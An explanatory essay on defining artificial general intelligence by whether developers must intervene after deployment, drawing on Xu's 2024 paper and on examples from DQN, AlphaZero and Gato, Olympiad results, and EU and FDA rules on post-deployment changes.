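# Defining artificial general intelligence by whether developers must intervene after deployment

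## What is the definition, and where does it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that extends across many kinds of problems. A chess program can only play chess, whereas an AGI could work on whatever problem came up. Researchers broadly agree on this but disagree about what makes a system general. Some consider only which tasks a system can do and how well it does them. Others call a system general if it can take on a new problem by itself. If its developers must first rework it, these researchers attribute the generality to the developers and their methods.

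No single person originated the idea of judging a system by the work it leaves to its developers. Bowen Xu of Temple University gives a concise version in a 2024 paper. Understanding it requires a few terms for the parts of an AI system and the people around it.

### Models, systems and people

Current AI systems are built around a model, a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Most models today are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a network's weights as numbers that represent the strength of those connections. To train a model, developers run a learning algorithm over a very large number of examples, and the algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, to improve its performance.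 The weights therefore hold what the model has learned. Developers also write source code, which contains human-readable instructions for training the model and later running it, but not what the model has learned.

Training a large model takes weeks or months of computing, followed by further rounds that refine it for its purpose. Developers then deploy the finished system, which means putting it to use. After deployment, the model applies what it learned, and its weights usually don't change. But developers can still update the system. Bengio and colleagues describe updates such as fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, and connecting the system to databases of recent facts.

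A product contains more than a model. In an example from the same report, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Engineers call the software around a model its harness, or scaffolding. *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) lists prompts, tools, rules for what the model gets to see, and routines for recovering from errors among its parts. A harness can extend what a model can do without changing its weights, for example by giving it a memory or a web browser.

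A developer is anyone who designs, trains or modifies a system, and a user is anyone who gives it tasks. One party can hold both roles. For example, a firm that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model is a user of the model and the developer of the chatbot.

### How the term arose

The founders of AI research wanted to build thinking machines. In the 1970s and 1980s, most of the field turned to problems in single domains and to special-purpose solutions, partly because the original aim had proved so hard, according to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction that Pei Wang of Temple University still updates. By the end of the century, "AI" mostly meant these narrower programs.

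Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities and needed a title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the provisional title was "Real AI", but he thought it too controversial. He conceded in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Ray Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for much the same thing. Goertzel disliked that phrase because its opposite, "weak AI", insulted the builders of existing systems, and because philosophers used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He learned only later that Mark Gubrud had written about artificial general intelligence in a 1997 article on future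 technologies. The book came out in 2006, the same year that about forty researchers met for the first AGI workshop.

Wang writes that many of these researchers saw AGI as simply the original AI, with a "G" added to set it apart from problem-specific work. Wang and Goertzel explained in 2007 that such a system would have the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience", not that it could already do everything. *What Is the Matter Here?*, their later introduction to the field, included the ability to generalize to fundamentally new areas in its account of general intelligence.

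The developer's role was an issue from the start. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's book, defined general intelligence as the ability, in principle, to learn anything. Peter Voss considered the ability to acquire knowledge and skills essential, and did not accept a large stock of them as a substitute. He expected generally intelligent systems to adjust to new data, surroundings and uses without changes to the program, because their capabilities would be "learned, not coded". The people operating a system could train it themselves. He complained that many existing systems could not get beyond their initial training set without reprogramming or retraining. He also argued that when people carefully select and format the data a program receives, part of the intelligence "resides in the human, not the software". Voss acknowledged that flexibility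 can weaken performance at a particular task. He argued that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, would not have become champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language and direct air traffic.

The term has since spread beyond this circle. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, it said AGI may have arrived or become imminent. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that by some older definitions the field reached AGI several years ago, and that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, which could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, wants a system that learns much better than people do from far less reading. Both men are talking about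 generality, but they disagree about whether a broad range of abilities is enough or how a system learns also matters.

### Xu's four descriptions

Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, looked for a definition that most researchers could accept. He began with four descriptions of AGI already in circulation, which come to this:

1. AGI is the goal that AI research began with and still ultimately pursues.
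2. "AGI" means what "AI" meant when the field began.
3. AGI systems are general-purpose. Nobody designs them for specific problems, and developers do not specify which problems they will solve.
4. AGI systems are general systems and not general algorithms. After deployment, no developer needs to intervene in the source code. An algorithm, by contrast, is general if developers can apply it to various problems by generating a solver instance for each.

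The first two are about history and match what Wang reports. The other two are about developers. A solver instance is the program or trained network that results from applying a general method to one problem. Developers can use the same general training method to produce one network that recognises tumours and another that forecasts electricity demand, but neither network can do the other's task.

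The two conditions on developers apply at different times, though they are easy to confuse because both keep the developer away from the particular problem. The condition about specifying problems limits what developers may settle in advance, when they design the system, while the condition about source code limits what they may have to do after deployment.

A system can meet either condition without the other. Suppose a team designs a learning program with no particular problem in mind, but has to intervene and alter the code whenever a customer brings a new kind of task. A pocket calculator needs no changes to its code after it leaves the factory, because its designers settled in advance every kind of problem it would face. Freedom from intervention is therefore an achievement only when the developers did not pick the problems. Together, the two conditions give a usable definition of a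 general system as one running system that takes on new problems without developer intervention.

Xu reports that definition as one of four earlier descriptions, names no author for any of them, and ends the list with "and so on". His own final definition is of a computer that adapts to an open environment with limited computational resources and satisfies certain principles, and it does not mention developers. An open environment is, roughly, one that can change in unforeseen ways and has no fixed list of problems.

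Xu notes that some researchers take "general" to mean able to solve problems that developers have not determined beforehand. He accepts this as a necessary condition of general intelligence but not a sufficient one. He also distinguishes a machine that executes an algorithm people worked out from one that finds its own way to solve a problem, without its designers directly modifying its code. For Xu, the difference is whether any adaptation takes place. He thus seems to treat managing without developers more as a sign of learning, which is what he cares about, than as learning itself.

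### The AI effect

Xu is suspicious of developer intervention partly because of how he reads the history of AI. In a recurring pattern commonly called the "AI effect", a machine masters a task that people thought required intelligence, and people then decide that the task did not require it. O'Toole (2024) traced the history of sayings about this pattern in *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*. He found a version from 1971 that defined AI as the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve properly by computer. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter credited Larry Tesler with the best-known form, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". For example, researchers made so much progress in symbolic mathematics, such as factoring polynomials, that people came to class it as part of the study of algorithms instead of AI.

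Xu argues that when critics looked back at a solved problem, they found that the human developers had solved it and the machine had not, because the machine never went through a process of acquiring knowledge about the problem. This reading is more charitable to the critics than the usual one, in which they keep changing their standards. It fits symbolic mathematics well, at least where people worked out the procedures and the computer carried them out.

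Two years earlier, Xu and Quansheng Ren of Peking University had described a related difficulty in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022). They wrote that an AGI should handle problems that are new both to it and to its developers. But once a developer has tested and debugged a system on a problem, the problem is no longer new, and the solution comes partly from the developer's experience. They called this the trap of developers' experience. A good score on a familiar problem may then show only how well the developers understood it.

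Xu's reading doesn't fully explain the AI effect in general. Some of the sayings that O'Toole collected have nothing to do with who solved the problem. One from 1982 was "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI". Observers might stop calling a machine intelligent once they saw how it worked, even if it had learned the skill entirely by itself.

Trained networks complicate the matter further. Nobody writes by hand the rules an image classifier uses to recognise a dog, so its developers did not solve that problem the way a programmer solves integration. But they did choose the problem, gather the pictures and run the training. Xu says that typical machine-learning systems exhibit intelligence while they are training and none when people test them afterwards. Many researchers would find that too severe.

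### What the definition leaves open

Consider a system that sorts a shop's customer emails. The shop starts selling in Portugal, and messages arrive in Portuguese.

If the system fails and a programmer writes new code for it, that is plainly developer intervention. But the description that Xu reports mentions only source code, and a modern model's skills are in its weights. The developers could retrain the model on Portuguese messages without changing any code. Read literally, the condition would let them do this for every new task and still call the system general, which can hardly be the intention. Voss had already mentioned retraining alongside reprogramming. Once retraining counts as intervention, though, it is hard to say what else should. The developers might leave the weights alone and add a translation tool to the harness. Osmani describes harness engineering as a routine in which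 an engineer who finds an agent making a mistake builds a fix so that the agent never makes it again. Some of those fixes are ordinary maintenance, and others amount to solving the problem for the agent. The shopkeeper might also type out a page of instructions, which is human help too, but from a user rather than a developer.

Suppose instead that the system handles the new messages immediately because its training data included Portuguese. No developer intervened, but it is doubtful that the system adapted, since it may only have used what it had already learned. Or suppose it does badly at first, improves as corrected examples appear in its input, and loses the improvement when that input is gone, all without any change to its weights. Whether this is adaptation depends on which internal changes count and how long they have to last.

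Xu's reason for caring how a system acquired its skill is scientific. Developers who aimed only at results could write a separate solution for each of many problems and combine them on one computer. The product might solve a great deal, but people would learn little from it about their own minds. A shopkeeper whose system sorts the mail correctly gains nothing today from knowing whether it learned Portuguese on the job or already knew it when deployed, but the difference matters when a change comes that nobody prepared the system for. How much it matters depends on how often such changes come. If developers prepare a system for enough changes in advance, very few others may remain, and it could then be hard to distinguish in use from a system that learns.

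## How does a general system differ from a general algorithm?

When a new task arrives, developers must use a general algorithm to produce another solver, whereas a general system can take on the task without their help. Both can look like a single AI that does many things, especially when a company gives all the algorithm's solvers one name.

### One algorithm, many networks

In 2015 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, published results for DQN, a method that trained neural networks to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its weights to gain more reward, in this case a higher score. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, explains that each network processed only the pixels on the screen and the score. The developers used the same network design and training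 procedure for every game, but they trained 49 separate networks, and a network that had learned one game could not play another well.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi, shows the same division more exactly, because its mathematics separates what the games share from what is particular to each. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built it around a neural network that takes a board position *s* and produces two outputs:

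(**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*)

Here **p** gives a probability for each possible move, *v* is a prediction of the game's result, and θ stands for the network's weights. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches through simulated continuations, guided by the network, and arrives at a better set of move probabilities, **π**. At the end of the game the rules give the result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts θ to reduce this quantity:

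*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is large when its move probabilities differ from those the search found, and the third penalizes large weights. Nothing in the formula refers to chess. The program stores everything it learns about chess in θ, and Silver and colleagues trained a separate θ for each game, starting from random values. They call each trained copy an "instance", the word Xu uses for the products of a general algorithm.

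Adapting AlphaZero to a new game took a new round of training and a little extra work by the developers, who supplied the rules, encoded the board and moves in a form the network could process, and scaled one setting to the typical number of legal moves. Using more than 5,000 specialised chips, the chess instance overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. Human experts had refined programs like Stockfish over decades, and Silver and colleagues note that nobody could transfer such a program to another problem without significant human effort. AlphaZero's method was far more general because it greatly reduced that effort, but the finished chess player, like Stockfish, could still play only chess.

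### One network, many tasks

Gato, a later DeepMind program, used a single network for all its tasks. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) converted text, images, button presses and robot joint movements into a common format, sequences of numbers, and trained the network to continue them. With the same weights, Gato could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a rudimentary conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Its current input determined which task it performed. In the game and robot tests, that input usually began with part of a recorded demonstration of the task.

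DeepMind, however, had chosen Gato's 604 tasks in advance and prepared for them. The training data for the simulated games and robots came from specialist programs that had already learned those environments. Gato reached at least half of the relevant specialist's score on more than 450 tasks.

Gato needed further training to do tasks outside the list. Ideally, Reed and colleagues wrote, it would learn a new task from demonstrations in its input. But it could take in only 1,024 items at a time, too few for an informative demonstration, so they fine-tuned the weights instead. All of Gato's robot training had shown a red block going onto a blue one. To teach it to put blue on green, people recorded 500 demonstrations on the real robot, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and the developers then trained the network further. It succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network that learned the new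 task from scratch succeeded in 0.5%. In a similar experiment with an Atari boxing game, the earlier training brought no benefit. Gato was thus a general system for the tasks on its list, but for other tasks it was at best a good starting point for its developers.

Current general-purpose models usually don't need this extra training when a user can describe the task in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports gains in programming, operating a computer, long office tasks and scientific reasoning, all in one model. Someone who wants the model to compare two leases types the request. Knowing whether a task is new to the model is harder than it was with Gato, because its training data has no short list of tasks to check against. A model can also accept a task without being good at it. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model set a record in July 2026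 on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, with a score of only 30.2%.

### Google DeepMind at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) allows a closer comparison because the problems are new every year while the format stays the same. Contestants, who have not yet started university, work on six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each, and must prove their answers. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42.

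In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two specialist systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and AlphaProof handled the rest by applying AlphaZero's algorithm to proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that people first translated the problems into formal language by hand for both systems. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved its problem in 19 seconds, but some of the others took up to three days. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

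The next year the company used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode of its general-purpose Gemini model for complex problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model worked directly from the official problem statements, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contest's time limit. The Olympiad's graders gave it 35 points for solving five problems, a gold-medal score.

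The developers didn't have to translate anything this time, but they had already given the model general tips on how to approach Olympiad problems, access to a curated collection of good solutions, and additional training that drew on theorem-proving data. It is hard to say how much this contributed. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI also scored 35, and *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI described its model as not specific to the Olympiad. The models that *MathArena* (2025) tested on the same problems scored below 40%. Some of that gap may come from preparation for the contest and some from better models or more computing. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* describes Deep Think's result as realising potential that earlier models already had.

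The two years also show that needing less help is different from learning more. AlphaProof, which depended on human translators, kept training during the 2024 contest. Its weights changed as it worked on variations of the problems that it generated itself, until it found full solutions. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the later *Nature* paper about AlphaProof, calls this "problem-specific adaptation". Deep Think needed no translators in 2025, and its weights stayed fixed during the contest. Luong and Lockhart say that developers had already trained it for such problems, and that it explored several possible solutions at once and combined them.

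In 2026, AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each achieved a perfect score of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as did seven of the 666 human contestants, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention during the test. Its model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest in a family of three, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei's entry was more specialised. 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, describes it as an agent optimised for the competition that translated the problems into formal language itself, which people had done for AlphaProof two years earlier.

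The investor Deedy Das also gave the 2026 problems to four other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all four scored 42. Das used these models but did not develop them, so this comes close to the ideal case of a general system, at least for Olympiad mathematics.

The table shows what developers had to do in each case when a new task arrived.

| System | New task | Work for developers |
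|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Another board game | Write code |
| DQN, 2015 | Another Atari game | Run new training |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Another board game | Encode the rules, board and moves, then run new training |
| Gato, 2022 | One of its 604 tasks | Nothing |
| Gato, 2022 | A task outside the list | Collect demonstrations and fine-tune the weights |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | An Olympiad problem | Translate the problem |
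| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | An Olympiad problem | Nothing, after training and tips for such problems |
| General-purpose models in Das's test, 2026 | An Olympiad problem | Nothing |

Where the last column has "Nothing", the developers may still have done a lot of work, but they did it earlier, and one round of it served many more tasks.

### Do specialists still perform better?

Xu argues for leaving AGI's problems open because, if developers specify them in advance, there is "most probably always" a special system that performs better than any general one.

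Gato provides a clean test of this because Reed and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design and size, about 1.2 billion weights, on Atari games alone. The second network beat the average human at 44 games, while Gato did so at 23. Gato had to use its weights for hundreds of other tasks as well, and Reed and colleagues thought a larger Gato might do better.

A more recent case also favours the specialist. First Proof is a set of ten research-level mathematics problems that AI systems had not seen before. In 2026, Scientific American reported that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of them. IMProofBench, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, used the same ChatGPT model at its core but could consult other companies' models when it got stuck. It did best, solving six or seven, although the article also mentions a significant cost. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans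 outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, puts the top score at six. A difference of one to three problems is weak evidence of how large the specialist's advantage usually is.

At the Olympiad, however, general systems have matched or beaten specialised ones. Gemini scored 35 points in 2025, beating the 28 that Google DeepMind's specialist systems had scored, though the field had progressed for a year between the two results. In 2026 the general-purpose models in Das's test equalled Huawei's competition agent at 42, the maximum score. There is also a historical argument against Xu. Reed and colleagues, citing Richard Sutton, note that generic models that make better use of computing power have tended to overtake specialised ones eventually.

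A modest form of Xu's claim still holds. He needs only one special system that does better, and developers can often produce one by taking the best general model and adding something for the problem. IMProofBench works this way, and 钟 sees the combination of a general base model with a specialised agent as an important trend. But such a specialist depends on the general model inside it, while the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat did not depend on one. The specialist's success is therefore poor evidence that developers could do without general models. Xu's claim also fails, at least by the contest's own scoring, once a general model gets full marks.

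### The bundle objection

If specialists usually perform best on problems fixed in advance, a developer who wants the best results on a long list of problems has a reason to collect specialists. Suppose the developer takes the 49 Atari networks and adds a small program that recognises the game on the screen and switches to the right network. The developer then adds AlphaZero's three instances, a tax calculator and several thousand other solvers, tuning each one by hand. The resulting product can do a great deal, and nobody changes its code or retrains any part of it after deployment. But it learns nothing, so its Breakout play will be the same after ten years.

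This bundle satisfies the condition that developers never intervene in the source code, which is a problem for anyone who thinks this condition is enough for AGI.

One reply is that the bundle has avoided intervention only because nobody has given it anything new. If it were given a fiftieth Atari game, the switch would have no suitable network to choose, and developers would have to train one. By definition, a general system must need no intervention when an unforeseen problem arrives, and having received none so far is not enough. This excludes both the bundle and a pocket calculator.

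A bundle of 49 separate Atari networks has no way to use skill at one task to help with another, so the existing networks would not help a fiftieth. This is the problem with the bundle, rather than its switch or its many parts. Scientific American describes ChatGPT-5.5 Pro itself as several models in one framework. Gato did carry skill between tasks. Its training on red and blue blocks gave it a large head start with blue and green ones, though its developers still had to fine-tune it.

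But the reply doesn't work against every program that never learns, because some of them can still solve problems their developers didn't foresee. Xu mentions exhaustive search, a method from the early years of AI that tries possibilities one by one until it finds a solution. Given a formal description of a puzzle its programmer had never heard of, a search program could solve it without any change to its code if the puzzle was small enough, but it would be no better at the next one. Xu concludes that exhaustive search is highly skilled at complex problems but not intelligent at all. It is less of a problem for the definition in practice, because the number of possibilities quickly becomes unmanageable and someone has to write the formal description.

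Operating without developer intervention is therefore not sufficient for AGI if AGI has to learn, as Xu believes. People who care only about results should not accept it as sufficient either, because a program that attempts every request and fails at most of them can run with as little intervention as one that succeeds. These people would have to add a standard for how many problems the system can solve and how well.

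The case for treating it as necessary is stronger. When developers have to train a new network for every game, the developers and their algorithm together can handle a wide range of games, but no single network can. Still, disqualifying a system the first time it needed help would be too strict. People rely on teachers and are still generally intelligent, and a system that needed its developers for one strange problem in ten thousand would be barely less general than one that never needed them. The condition makes more sense as a matter of degree. Gato needed 500 demonstrations to reverse its habits with coloured blocks, and a system that needed five would have been closer to general.

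## Which kinds of human help count as developer intervention?

The description Xu reports, in which "no human developers need to intervene in the source code", leaves out retraining and several other kinds of help. Xu wants to tell whether the machine or its developers solved a problem. For that purpose, help counts as intervention if developers supply part of the solution after the problem has come up, in code or in any other form.

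The table applies both the literal wording and this purpose to seven kinds of help, and compares each with the help that people get.

| Help after deployment | Does the literal wording exclude it? | Does the purpose exclude it? | Do people get similar help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning for a task | No | Yes | Partly, in school |
| New harness code for a task | Yes, if the harness is part of the system | If it contains much of the solution | Yes, as tools and checklists |
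| A task-specific prompt from developers | No | If it contains much of the solution | Yes, as instructions |
| Chosen data and rewards | No | Partly | Yes, as lessons and marks |
| Documents or teaching from users | No | No | Yes |
| More computing power | No | No, within limits | Only as extra time, paper or colleagues |
| Safety fixes | Yes, if they change the code | Only if they add a missing skill | Yes, as rules and supervision |

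### Retraining, tools and prompts

When developers fine-tune a model for a new task, they identify the problem, gather the examples and decide when the model has learned enough, so much of the solution is theirs. A school does similar things for a child, but the child's brain also learns outside lessons, while the weights of most deployed models change only when developers run the training algorithm. If a system detected its own failures and updated its own weights, the change would count as adaptation rather than developer intervention.

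Experts who proposed legal definitions of general AI disagreed about this too. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) collects definitions proposed for European Union law. Engler and Renda treated a system's suitability for further training on specific tasks as a mark of generality. One of Moës's proposals required a system to perform a broad range of tasks, such as ten or more from an official list, "without substantial modification". A model that could do little until developers fine-tuned it, but was easy to fine-tune for almost anything, would fit Engler and Renda's definition better than Moës's.

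If the harness is part of the system, writing new code for it breaks the literal rule, but a plain English prompt that does the same job doesn't. Suppose the developers of the shop's email sorter respond to the Portuguese messages by adding a translation tool. The sorter still has to work out what each customer wants, like an employee who has been given a dictionary. If the developers instead write a prompt that matches every common Portuguese complaint to the right folder, they have done most of the work themselves, and an employee could follow the same list without learning Portuguese.

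Some prompts contain nothing about the particular problem. Uuk and colleagues mention that researchers improved language models' results by adding "Let's think step by step" to their prompts. This is general advice, so it would be odd to credit the researchers with the answers. A harness that a model builds for itself isn't the developers' work, although they may have supplied the means to build it.

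### Data, rewards and teaching

Choosing training data before deployment is preparation, not intervention. Choosing data or rewards afterwards, for a particular problem, comes closer to intervention.

An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows how hard it can be to divide credit between humans and AI. In 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude-based agents an open research problem about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, although their result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

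The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Any user sets goals. Writing a good rubric is closer to a developer's job, because it lets the agents measure their progress, which can be one of the hardest parts of research. Students get the same kind of help from exam marks, but people still credit them with what they learn.

Teaching by users is the easiest kind of help to classify, because it clearly does not count as developer intervention. A shopkeeper who explains the refund policy to a new assistant has not done the assistant's job, and a system that can use such an explanation shows some of the ability the definition is meant to capture. Users can also uncover abilities that a product's developers did not intend to offer. Uuk and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on OpenAI's language model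 GPT-3. Its developers had customised the model for one purpose, but users found prompts that unlocked its other capabilities.

A company could exploit a loophole, however, by having its engineers write out solutions and upload them as "user documents", so the helper's job title can't settle whether the help counts as developer intervention. A better test is whether an ordinary user who understood the task but not how the system worked could have given the same help. Such a user could have supplied the refund policy, but not a document that engineers carefully tuned to a model's known weaknesses.

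### Computing power and safety fixes

Extra computing power contains no information about how to solve a problem, so it isn't intervention in the sense that matters most to Xu. But he makes limited resources part of his definition of AGI. He accepts the objection that this requirement is trivial for special-purpose algorithms, because people can always expand a system's resources to meet the algorithms' demands, but he rejects it for general-purpose systems. In an open environment, no fixed amount of memory or speed will always be enough, and the system has to manage what it has, for example by deciding what to forget. If developers had to buy new hardware for every unfamiliar problem, they would be relieving the system of the job of managing limited resources.

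Safety fixes show that the literal wording can be too strict as well as too lax. Engineers who close a security hole have intervened in the system's source code, possibly because the system badly needed it, but they haven't solved any user's problem. Other safety fixes do supply a skill. If a delivery robot keeps blocking wheelchairs because it doesn't recognise them, and its developers train it to recognise them, they have taught it something it failed to learn by itself.

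### Needing intervention and permitting it

A system needs no developer intervention if it can handle new problems by itself. Whether its developers can still change or stop it is a separate question, about control rather than ability. An experienced surgeon can operate without supervision but still has to accept the hospital's reviews. A space probe with a simple fixed program may drift out of radio range, after which nobody can alter it, but it will fail in the first situation its program doesn't cover.

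Xu imagines future AIs that help people "independently explore the unknown environments on remote planets". Such a machine would need to manage without its designers because their help might arrive too late, but the designers could still send it commands. The description Xu reports is about what developers *need* to do, so a company could build an AGI by this standard and retain full power to correct it, retrain it or shut it down.

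Under European law, a system's ability to work alone may be a reason for more control. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain which AI products the EU's AI Act regulates. They say that systems that can operate with little or no human intervention may bring additional risks in some uses, and that providers should consider a system's level of autonomy when they plan human oversight.

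### When the developer is an AI

The description Xu reports refers to *human* developers, so a system can satisfy the literal wording even if an AI rewrites its code.

AI already does much of this work. Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's share reached 75% in April, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the code. Models also direct some of the research. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026).

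Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a theory of general intelligence for this situation several years earlier. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from the idea that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. Developing a capability means building a system that has it, and the builder doesn't have to change itself. General intelligence can therefore be a service that develops other services, such as translation or aircraft design. Drexler wrote in his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, that "Automated service development is general intelligence". The services it develops can be narrow and don't have to learn.

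The theory depends on separating learning from competence. Drexler observes that people call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories might still solve difficult problems. This separation is standard in software, where developers can release a fixed version produced by a learning process that runs elsewhere. Drexler thinks this arrangement is usually better. A translation program doesn't need to include the machinery for training translation programs, and a central development service can combine the experience of many copies. Self-driving cars, for example, could supply millions of miles of experience a day.

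Suppose an automated development service maintains the shop's email sorter. When the sorter fails on Portuguese messages, the service detects the problem, collects examples, trains a new version, tests it and installs it overnight. Whether the system needed outside help depends on where we draw its boundary. If the system is the sorter alone, it needed outside help and learned nothing. If the system includes the development service, it adapted to a new problem without any human help. Drexler makes a similar point about "self modification", writing that the term may come naturally when new code automatically replaces old code and it is convenient to regard the process as internal to the system.

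Moving the boundary also weakens the contrast between a general system and a general algorithm. If an AI did the work that AlphaZero's developers did for each new game, that AI, the algorithm and the trained networks would together form a system that could learn new board games by itself, even though each network would still play only one game.

A system doesn't become general just because someone redraws its boundary. If the boundary included the engineers, every successful AI company would count as a general system. Anyone who draws a wide boundary should also count the resources used by everything inside it. The email sorter may run on a cheap computer, but a sorter that includes its own development service also uses the time and hardware needed for training. Xu's condition of limited resources then applies to the whole system.

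Even with a wide boundary, today's AI companies still rely on people. Anthropic reports that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying them out, and that no AI system can yet develop its own successor with full autonomy. Here too, a system can permit help it doesn't need. It needs engineers to choose a research direction when the model would choose badly, but engineers who approve code that would have worked anyway may only be keeping control. A report that engineers approve all of a company's AI-written code doesn't show how often their approval made a difference.

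### Rules for changes after deployment

Regulators have faced a practical version of this problem, because a product that changes after approval may no longer be the product they approved. Their rules show what else is at stake when a deployed system learns, although they define regulated products rather than AGI.

The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's guidelines describe adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so the same input may produce a different result. Because of the word "may", a system doesn't need this ability to fall under the law. It does need some autonomy, but a program that produces its own output from data a person typed in has enough. Autonomy here means independence from the people operating a system, and has nothing to do with whether developers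 later have to rework it. A model with permanently fixed weights can therefore be an AI system in European law, while Xu would say that something unable to learn isn't intelligent at all. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on the definition's meaning.

The Act also allows for changes that developers plan in advance. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But under Article 43(4), if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

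The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer ordinarily has to make a new submission before making changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law that Congress passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead ask the agency to authorize changes in advance, in a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that such a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their benefits and risks.

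The plan can cover both changes that people make and changes that the software makes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". Healthcare Dive reports that manufacturers should also state whether a change will be the same on every device or will vary with the clinic or patient. A device could keep adapting to one hospital's patients without a new submission each time, but only in ways its manufacturer had described beforehand. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the authorization covers changes only if the manufacturer makes them exactly as the plan prescribes. This condition excludes much of what Xu wants from an AGI, which is supposed to adapt to changes that nobody foresaw.

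### Why developers freeze released models

Developers often have a good reason to stop a model from learning after release, even if they know how to let it continue. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the main drawback of learning during deployment is the loss of certification, not the computing time it takes. After its release, a model accumulates benchmark results, reports from testers who tried to make it misbehave, tests with other software and sometimes an outside body's approval. All of these apply to one exact file of weights. Fine-tuning produces a different file, so the operator has to repeat the testing and any approval.

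Liu and colleagues tried to reduce this burden. Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights, so a small range of values rounds to each stored number. Their method adds knowledge by changing the weights only within those ranges, and it stores the changes separately. Rounding the updated weights gives back the original file exactly, so an operator can always return to the version that passed the tests.

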